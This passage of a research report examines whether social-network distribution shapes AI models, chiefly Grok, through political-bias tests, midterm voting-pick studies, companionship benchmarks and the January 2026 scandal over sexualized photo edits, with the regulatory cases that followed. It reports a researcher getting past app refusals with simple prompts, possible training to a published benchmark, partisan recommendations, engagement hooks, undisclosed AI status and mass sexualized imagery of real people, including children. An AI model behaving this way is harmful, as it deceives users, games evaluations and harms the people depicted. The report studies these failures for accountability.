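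| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-leaning arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning arguments only |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Without the 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the Post's system prompt | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

A question counted as fringe unless at least 30% of Democrats favored the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favored the right-leaning one. This rule removed questions such as whether the US should conquer territory for its resources, on which most Republicans would reject the answer the Post counted as right-leaning.

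But on the remaining questions, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers still showed some preference for the left, although most also presented the other side. The figure for Claude was 29.5%. Two AI models did most of the scoring, with some human checks. The replication did not include Grok, so we don't know whether Grok's 40% would have fallen as far.

The word limit's effect is relevant to public threads, where Grok's replies also have to be short. The effect there would probably be smaller, because the reply bot's limit in May 2025 allowed about four times as many words as the Post did. Still, a social network's format could make an assistant's answers more one-sided even if its developer wanted balance and ignored engagement metrics.

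### Standalone assistants as a baseline

GPT-5.5 leaned further left than Grok in the Post's test. Part of the difference between them comes from ChatGPT's own lean, so a researcher cannot treat ChatGPT as neutral and attribute the whole difference to X. Gemini would be a better baseline on the Post's measure, but another measure might favor a different one.

Vetto, a company that evaluates AI models, tested election neutrality in conversations of 26 to 30 messages with a simulated user. Grok 4.3 passed most often, at 72%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 57% and GPT-5.5 at 34%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most balanced model in the Post's test, came last of the five at 30%. The results suggest that presenting both sides in 30 words and staying neutral through a long conversation are different skills.

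Averages can also hide how extreme a model's answers are, which matters most for engagement, because extreme answers in opposite directions can cancel out. Promptfoo's *Evaluating political bias in LLMs* compared four models on a seven-point scale and found all of them left of center, with Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 closest to neutral. But Grok was the most likely to take extreme positions, and it tended to disagree when the other models agreed. Such provocative answers could attract replies on X, though they would also suit an owner who wants Grok to be "based".

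Some of the leftward lean in standalone models has causes unrelated to distribution. The replication of the Post's test points to models' deference to expert consensus, training data from countries where policies such as public healthcare are less controversial, and developers who are more liberal than the American public. It also cites a 2024 finding by Fulay and colleagues that reward models trained only for truthfulness tend to develop a modest left lean. Grok learned from much of the same public text, which may explain why it often leans left despite Musk's complaints.

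### A forced choice in nearly 500 elections

The clearest difference between Grok and a standalone company's model appeared in October 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections. Convovo, a research and design studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races for Congress and governor. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), the prompt required one name and included the instruction "Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding." Both models could search the web.

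Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%. The two models agreed in fewer than 10% of races. Antipov explains that the percentages count only answers that named a major-party candidate. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) instead applies the 92% to all the races, which would be correct only if Grok named a major-party candidate in every race.

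GPT's preference was slightly further from an even split between the parties than Grok's. An even split is not an obvious standard of fairness, because good voting advice depends on what the voter wants, and Convovo's question said nothing about the voter except the race. Another test, *LLMs as voting advice machines*, gave models voters' descriptions of their own views, and Grok 4.1 Fast recommended each major party between 45% and 49% of the time. Grok 4.1 Fast is an older model, so the two results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that Grok does not recommend Republicans to everyone who asks.

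Neither consumer app would recommend a candidate when Convovo ran the same test there. xAI's chat prompt from July 2025 had allowed Grok to ignore demands for a partisan answer, which may explain its app's refusal if a similar instruction was still in use. OpenAI objected that the API does not reflect how people experience ChatGPT. This is a fair objection to using the percentages to describe the app. However, Parikh later got around the refusals with simple prompts. The apps' recommendations then largely matched the earlier ones, so the refusals seem to hide the preference without removing it.

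The models' picks followed each district's politics only weakly, whereas a closer match would be expected if the models were trying to please local voters. In heavily Republican districts, GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 races, and in heavily Democratic ones, Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72. Grok picked Republicans less often in those Democratic districts (about 65%) than it did overall (92%), so something about the race influenced its choices. Parikh noticed that Grok was more likely to choose the Democrat when the Republican faced a scandal such as sexual harassment claims.

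### What search contributed to Grok's choices

At the request of the news site TechCrunch, Parikh repeated 30 of the races, giving the models the candidates' names but no internet access. GPT picked the Democrat in 24 races and the Republican in one, and declined to choose in five. Grok refused in 27 races and chose the Democrat in the other three. Bot Mutiny, Begeek and Antipov all report these figures, but Bot Mutiny and Antipov both credit TechCrunch, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

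The change from usually choosing to refusing 27 times out of 30 is too large to be chance. But the three Democratic picks are almost no evidence of Grok's underlying lean, because a model with no preference would have a one-in-eight chance of picking the Democrat all three times.

Parikh concluded that GPT's preference was in its weights, while Grok's depended on what it searched for and found. This fits the Times's finding that "Unprompted Grok" was fairly neutral and the Post's finding that Grok 4.3 leaned left. But what a model finds depends partly on what it chooses to search for. Grok searched more often for candidates' positions on immigration, taxes, energy and crime, while GPT searched more for healthcare and abortion. Parikh suspected that both models were looking for reasons to support an existing lean. Without the web, Grok may have had too little information about the candidates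 to justify the choice it would otherwise have made.

X appeared in 41% of Grok's answers, though the accounts differ slightly on what this means. Bot Mutiny describes X as part of Grok's search results, whereas Begeek says Grok directed users to X. A post in the search results may have had little influence on the answer.

Even if Grok used every post it found, X cannot explain most of its Republican picks. Suppose the 92% of picks that went to Republicans and the 41% of answers with X in their search results refer to the same set of answers. Then 59% of the answers had nothing from X in their search results, and 8% favored a Democrat. If all the Democratic picks came from answers without X, Republicans still got 51 of those 59 percentage points, or 86%. The calculation is approximate, because the 92% leaves out answers that named no major-party candidate and the 41% may include them.

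Other sources probably mattered at least as much. A conservative Christian voter guide appeared in 39% of Grok's answers, and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, appeared in 23%. Grok also used nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia. GPT relied mainly on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit, and OpenAI has content deals with the last three. Business relationships can also influence which sources a standalone assistant uses, although the reports do not show that these deals changed which ones GPT used.

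A cleaner test would ask Grok the same questions with X search on and off, while leaving the rest of the web available. Researchers can already do this. Miyazaki and Hall included a web-only version of Grok 4.1 Fast in a study of party recommendations in Japan's election, with 36,300 observations across five models. Researchers could also give Grok and GPT the pages that the other found. If the recommendations changed with the pages, retrieval would be the cause, but if each model still recommended the same party, the lean would have to come from its training or instructions.

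Convovo found that every request to Grok through the API carried about 1,240 tokens (roughly 900 English words) of text that the researchers had not written and could not see or remove. This text could be "hidden instructions", as Parikh suggested, or routine descriptions of how to use the search tools. Counting the tokens again with the tools switched off would help distinguish these explanations.

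This discovery weakens the common assumption that the API shows Grok without xAI's instructions. If xAI adds political instructions there, a test through the API measures their effects together with those of the model's training. Musk has given more than $445 million to support Republicans in the 2026 midterms, and a 92% Republican result looks like what he would want. But Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch's report contained no evidence that donations shaped either model's answers.

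### Whether users want a political slant

Optimizing for engagement would produce partisan answers only if such answers kept people coming back. The Dartmouth and Stanford researchers tested something close to this by showing AI answers to a nationally representative sample of 10,000 Americans. Participants preferred neutral answers even to those that matched their own party's views. Training an assistant on the approval of such people should make it more balanced.

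X's users may be different. The people who ask Grok for fact-checks there are disproportionately Republican, and people can also use its public answers to try to win arguments. Someone can sincerely rate a balanced answer higher in a survey and still return more often to a bot that takes their side in arguments. Platforms have the data to compare these reactions, but none of the newspaper tests could measure them.

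Personalization offers a more direct test of demand, because if a model's answers are shaped by what users want to hear, they should differ from person to person. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project, examined this with 160 ChatGPT users in five states in the last days before the midterms. Each user asked the same election questions twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations switched on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, which were not told which answers were personalized, scored them from −3 (most favorable to Democrats) to +3 (most favorable to Republicans).

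With memory on, ChatGPT's answers moved 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's own party. The effect is small, and the judges found an outright recommendation in only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The slant seemed to come from what ChatGPT emphasized, since its sources and tone hardly changed. The results are preliminary, but they show that an assistant without a social network can adapt its political answers to the user.

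The same method would work for Grok. Researchers could recruit X users from different parties and have them ask identical questions with personalization on and off. They could also compare private answers with public replies, because only public replies have an audience to please. If Grok favored Republicans no matter who asked, that would point to its owner or its sources, while a lean that followed each user's party would point to user demand. Showing that xAI rewarded such answers would still require internal records.

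Vetto's results are some evidence that xAI has not trained Grok to yield to its users. Its test was meant to detect models that give in to a user's preferred ideology, and Grok 4.3 did best. But the benchmark's simulated users have no X profiles or followers, so Grok's score does not rule out that it adapts to users on X.

### The shortage of tests on Meta AI

None of the tests by the Times, the Post or Convovo included Meta AI, so most claims about the politics of platform assistants are claims about Grok. ISD, a research organization that studies extremism and disinformation, did include Meta's Muse Spark in its September 2026 test of default consumer models. ISD asked each model 15 ordinary voter questions, such as when and how to vote, and five questions per state about past controversies or disputed claims.

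The two platform assistants, Muse Spark and Grok 4.3, were accurate 61% and 66% of the time, compared with 89% for ChatGPT's GPT-5.5. Weaker models or search tools could explain the gap, and a mistake about a registration deadline does not necessarily favor either party. To find out whether Meta's networks affect its assistant's politics, researchers could ask Meta AI the same contested questions in WhatsApp, Instagram and its separate app, and repeat them after each new model.

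## Tests of user retention, companionship and sexual content across assistants

Tests of how assistants treat lonely or bored users, like tests of their politics, cover Grok far better than Meta AI or Snapchat's My AI. They are still useful because an owner's political views would not explain why a chatbot calls itself a friend or tries to stop a user from leaving. If X's metrics have shaped Grok, how it talks to users in private is one of the likelier places to find the effect.

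### What the tests count as retention

Outsiders rarely see how many people return to an assistant, so researchers look for behavior that might bring users back. DarkBench, a benchmark that Kran and colleagues published in 2025, has a category called user retention. Its grading question, which *SteeringSafety* (2025) reproduces, is whether the chatbot tries to "foster a sense of friendship with the user", for instance by answering as if it were human. This measures persona rather than retention. Claims of friendship may drive users away, and ending every answer with a good question may keep people talking without any such claim.

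DarkBench tests for a more political kind of sycophancy. It counts even slight dishonesty that reinforces a user's echo chamber, such as encouraging climate skepticism in someone who mentions reading about it in a conservative newspaper. This definition could exclude much of the flattery that OpenAI found in GPT-4o, since a model can praise a bad business plan without addressing the user's worldview.

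Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*, ran a newer and broader test. With input from psychologists and trust-and-safety practitioners, they wrote a code of conduct for chatbots, which asks them to be open about not being human, to protect people's relationships with one another, and not to prolong conversations for their own sake. The benchmark checks for nine violations:

- imitating human hesitations or overly casual speech
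- saying "we" as if the chatbot were human
- failing to disclose that it is an AI to someone who treats it as a person
- inventing a personal life
- claiming emotions
- deferring to users who are wrong
- flattering them unprompted
- offering itself as a replacement for human company
- using "engagement hooks", meaning any tactic that extends the conversation or encourages return visits beyond what the user asked for

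Most benchmarks of this kind use invented prompts, but Huang and colleagues started from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations that people shared in exchange for free access. They used a series of increasingly capable models to search 1.4 million English messages for small talk in which ChatGPT had broken one of the rules. After removing duplicates, they had 322 opening messages. They had other models rewrite near-misses into 647 more messages that were more likely to provoke a violation. Three older models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, answered all 969 messages. Whenever any of the three broke a rule, that rule became a check for that message, which produced 3,147 checks.

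### Grok's move from worst to best

Huang and colleagues tested 26 models from six companies, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. Grok 3 broke the rules in 67.3% of checks, more than any other model. Grok 4.7, which xAI released 19 months later, broke them in 13.8%, the lowest rate of any model.

| Model | Developer | Share of checks violated |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | xAI | 67.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | xAI | 37.7% |
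| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 13.8% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 39.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 27.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 19.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 30.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 28.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 33.6% |

(The figures for Grok 4.3, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.8 Flash are averages of each model's rates on the real and rewritten messages, weighted by the number of checks.)

X was distributing Grok throughout those 19 months, so distribution alone cannot explain both results. Grok 3's score is consistent with xAI having trained it for engagement, but models from DeepSeek, which has no social network, stayed at around 60%, so a developer doesn't need a social network to produce a high-scoring model. Grok 4.7's score shows that a company with a social network can produce a more restrained model than its standalone competitors do.

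xAI may have trained Grok 4.7 for the test, because the opening messages had been public since May 2026 and the model came out in September. Huang and colleagues checked this with 229 longer conversations that they had selected from WildChat and kept unpublished. Grok 4.7 again had the lowest rate, at 20.1% of checks, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 24.0%. xAI could still have trained Grok to follow the published rules in general, but that would be a real change in its behavioral target.

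The choice of judge does not seem to matter much. The ranking hardly changed when GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, and there is no obvious reason why Claude would favor Grok over Anthropic's own models.

A more serious problem is that each check records a fault found in an older model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. If Grok had a fault that those models lacked, such as goading people into an argument, the benchmark would not include it. This probably helps Grok in comparisons with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, but it cannot explain the improvement from Grok 3 to Grok 4.7, since both were tested with the same checks.

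The overall score also combines very different faults, and only the engagement hooks relate closely to time spent or return visits. A model can score well overall but badly on one item. Grok 4.7 failed to disclose that it was an AI in 53.1% of the relevant checks, and GPT-6 Astra failed in 58.9%. These rates do not describe everyday conversations, because the researchers chose messages that tend to provoke violations.

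The benchmark also doesn't measure whether a model's replies would have kept users talking or driven them away. In the longer conversations, each model received the recorded exchange up to a given message and wrote the next reply, but the user's following message was already fixed, regardless of the reply.

### The products built on these models

Huang and colleagues tested models, apparently through APIs, so their scores don't reflect the instructions in consumer apps. The prompt for Ani, xAI's jealous and flirtatious companion, conflicts with several of the rules, but Grok 4.7 would still score 13.8% if Ani ran on it. A company could make its basic model more reserved while moving clingy behavior into optional characters, and an API test would measure only the improvement.

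Whether Ani would violate the code is debatable, because the rules are defaults that an informed adult may override, for example by asking for role-play. An adult who pays for a flirtatious character has arguably overridden them. This exception does not cover teenagers, but the benchmark offers little evidence about them because WildChat leaves out conversations identified as coming from minors. Meta's red-team tests used different prompts, so their results cannot replace the missing evidence.

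My AI could provide a much cleaner comparison than Grok. Snap launched it on an OpenAI model, so researchers could send the same messages to My AI and ChatGPT while both ran on the same underlying model. Any consistent difference would then come from what Snap or OpenAI had added, not from pretraining. Researchers would have to run the test inside Snapchat, because an API test would score OpenAI's model twice. If My AI claimed friendship or discouraged goodbyes more often than ChatGPT, that would be better evidence of a social network's influence than anything in the Grok scores. If My AI were more cautious, that would be evidence that a social network's concerns about its younger users can outweigh its interest in keeping them on the app.

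None of the 26 models came from Meta or Snap, so xAI was the only developer in the benchmark whose assistant reaches people mainly through its own social network. With only one such company, more checks cannot separate the platform's effects from the company's.

Studies that observe real users are also hard to interpret because people choose their assistant. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of chatbot users, concludes that Grok attracts those who find other assistants too restrictive. Its users rated it below ChatGPT for content creation (3.08 against 3.46) and technical tasks (3.31 against 3.65). If people come to Grok because it refuses less, the former employees' estimate that more than half of its traffic was sexual may reflect who uses it as much as how xAI designed it.

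### Image editing on X

Studying a sudden change on the network itself might avoid some of these problems. On December 29, 2025, X gave users a feature for altering real photos with Grok, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. People asked Grok to undress women and children in photos or put them in sexual poses, and Grok posted the results publicly.

The best-known estimate of the scale comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. As MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) describes, the center took a random sample of 20,000 from the more than 4.6 million images that Grok posted on X during the period and classified them with the help of AI. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the count of sexualized images in the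 sample as 12,995. The estimate follows by scaling up:

12,995 / 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million

Using the same method, the center estimated that about 23,000 of the images appeared to show children. That estimate is based on only about 100 images in the sample. Sampling error would typically change the total of 3 million by no more than about 31,000 in either direction, or 1%, but it could change the estimate for children by about 4,500, or 20%.

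Classification errors also matter more for the smaller figure. If the software wrongly identified a child in one of every 1,000 sampled images, and nobody caught the mistakes, it would add 20 images to a true count of about 80. The center did not assess whether the people in the images had consented, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. Its count of sexualized images may therefore include images of adults who had consented, though a child cannot consent.

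A separate estimate supports the general scale of the center's findings. The New York Times' *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) counted 4.4 million images in nine days and conservatively estimated that at least 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women. The center's higher figure of 65% also includes sexualized images of men and children. Its figure for women, just under two million, is about 43% of all the images it covered.

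Both estimates describe the surge in images well, but neither compares it with the periods before and after. The center's sample runs from the day X introduced the feature to January 9, the day X first restricted it. The center also did not count images that people made privately in the Grok app or with other companies' tools, so its figures do not show how much of the demand was specific to X.

Still, X's contribution to the harm is fairly clear. The photos were already on the network, strangers could request edits in public, and Grok posted the results in replies where other users could see them and copy the idea. This could happen without rewarding the model for engagement during training. An unchanged, permissive model could have caused far more damage once X made it available alongside users' photos.

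### Restrictions on X and in the Grok app

At the start of January, X's Safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that X referred the BBC to this statement when asked about the images. X thus held users responsible, much as a social network does for ordinary posts, even though Grok made these images and posted them from its own account.

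X limited the feature to paying users on January 9. On January 14 it added technical barriers against undressing real people in images and blocked the feature in places where such images are illegal. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X* attributes these further restrictions to pressure from European regulators.

Limiting the feature to paying users is the step that most resembles a subscription incentive. It reduced the number of people who could misuse the feature, but for five days it also made the feature a benefit of paying. xAI had turned off Grok's reply bot within a day during the July 2025 failure, so it knew how to act faster. But xAI may also have chosen the limit because paying users are easier to identify and serving fewer users takes less computing power. Without internal messages, the limit is weak evidence that revenue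 guided the decision.

The scandal may have helped Grok commercially. In its investigation of xAI, The Washington Post reported that downloads of the Grok app rose 72% in January. That could have given the company a reason to tolerate controversy, but a rise after the scandal does not show that anyone planned it, and news coverage alone would make some people curious about the app.

The restrictions also differed between X and the standalone Grok app. On January 22, after the changes on X, Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* said that the app reportedly still undressed real people. By then X had the tighter rules, probably because Grok's output there was public. This is the opposite of what one would expect if a social network always made an assistant more permissive.

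Those rules may not have fully worked. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites Reuters tests in which Grok still made sexualized images of people, even when told that those people had not consented. The October article does not give the date of the tests or the version of Grok tested.

### The British investigation

British law gives companies a reason to treat an assistant on a social platform differently from its standalone version. The media regulator Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act, which covers services where users can encounter each other's content. In a February update, Ofcom (2026) said it could investigate Grok's images on X but not illegal images created by the standalone Grok service. Images that a chatbot makes without searching the internet generally fall outside the act unless they are pornographic or users can share them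 with others on the service. Services that generate pornographic images must check users' ages.

Distribution through a social network can subject an assistant to stricter laws than a standalone assistant would face. A company could respond by making the assistant safer or by moving risky features into a separate app. xAI's restrictions in January resembled the second response, whether or not the law was the reason.

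Ofcom opened its investigation on January 12. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, began investigating X and xAI on February 3. Ofcom also planned for its researchers to test X and Grok on X in February and March, using accounts and devices that Ofcom managed. Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation, describes this as a behavioral audit. Such an audit examines the consumer product, which the academic benchmark does not.

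On October 14, Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom had found that some accounts without age verification could reach pornography on X, and X fixed the problem, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom said the problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had prompted the investigation. It had not issued a provisional notice, which would set out any violations, and it gave no results from the audit. If Ofcom finds that X broke the law, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

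### The European and American cases

The European Commission's case deals more directly with Grok's integration with X. On January 26, the Commission began to investigate whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of deploying Grok's functions there, according to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify risks from their services before harm occurs. PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks* reports that the Commission also extended an older case to cover X's switch to a Grok-based system for recommending posts. The Commission is examining both of Grok's roles on X, but not whether one affected the other through training.

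The Commission had not reached a decision by December 3, when Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, wrote that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. One of the reports classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Vergnolle argues from the legal and technical links between the two services that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have included it, but this is not an official finding. Vergnolle also writes that users generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. This figure is a CCDH estimate that could be too high or too low, and no court has ruled on the individual images.

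If the Commission agrees with Vergnolle about X's duty, it will have established that X neglected to consider how Grok might behave on its network, but not that X wanted the images for the attention they brought. French prosecutors are investigating something closer to that motive. According to a Le Monde report that Vergnolle cites, they suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value. If they can prove it, the episode would involve both the owner's wishes and the network's commercial interest, which would make it hard to treat the two as rival explanations.

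California opened an inquiry into X soon after Ofcom did, according to the law firm CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*. On November 23, the Democratic attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies over Grok's sexualized images, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026). They allege that the company deliberately removed safeguards from the image generator, according to Focal News' *Virginia and Oregon Sue SpaceX Over Grok's Sexualized Imagery* (2026). The company replied that it condemns such content and will pursue bad actors.

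These are allegations, but the lawsuits could produce better evidence than the regulators' cases, as New Mexico's suit against Meta did. Internal messages from xAI might show whether staff discussed downloads, subscriptions or time spent on X when deciding what the image editor would allow.

### Safety staffing and other causes

A shortage of safety staff could explain much of the episode, even if engagement metrics played no part. Vergnolle cites the Washington Post's report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok's AI features had about 89 million users at the end of that year, roughly 30 million for each member of a team of three. A team that small could hardly test a new image editor thoroughly, whether the editor was part of a social network or a separate app.

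Staffing still depends partly on the network, though. A company that wants attention may decide it can do without a larger safety team. Vergnolle suggests this in arguing that xAI removed its safeguards, or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. The neglect could also come from Musk's dislike of restrictions or from the ordinary rush to catch up with larger competitors.

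Comparing X with the Grok app removes some of these differences, because the same company ran both. If the app did keep undressing people in images after X had stopped, the permissiveness was not confined to the social network, and company-wide choices are the more likely cause. X would then mostly explain how many people made such images and how many saw them. The comparison would be stronger if Engadget's report had counted prompts and refusals on both X and the app.

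The most useful next test of persona would also hold the model fixed. Researchers could send the WildChat messages to Grok through the API, in the Grok app and in the private chat on X, then repeat them after each update. They could also test the public bot, but only with invented messages, because posting strangers' accounts of loneliness in a public thread would be unkind. Engagement hooks that appeared only on X would suggest that the network is a cause.
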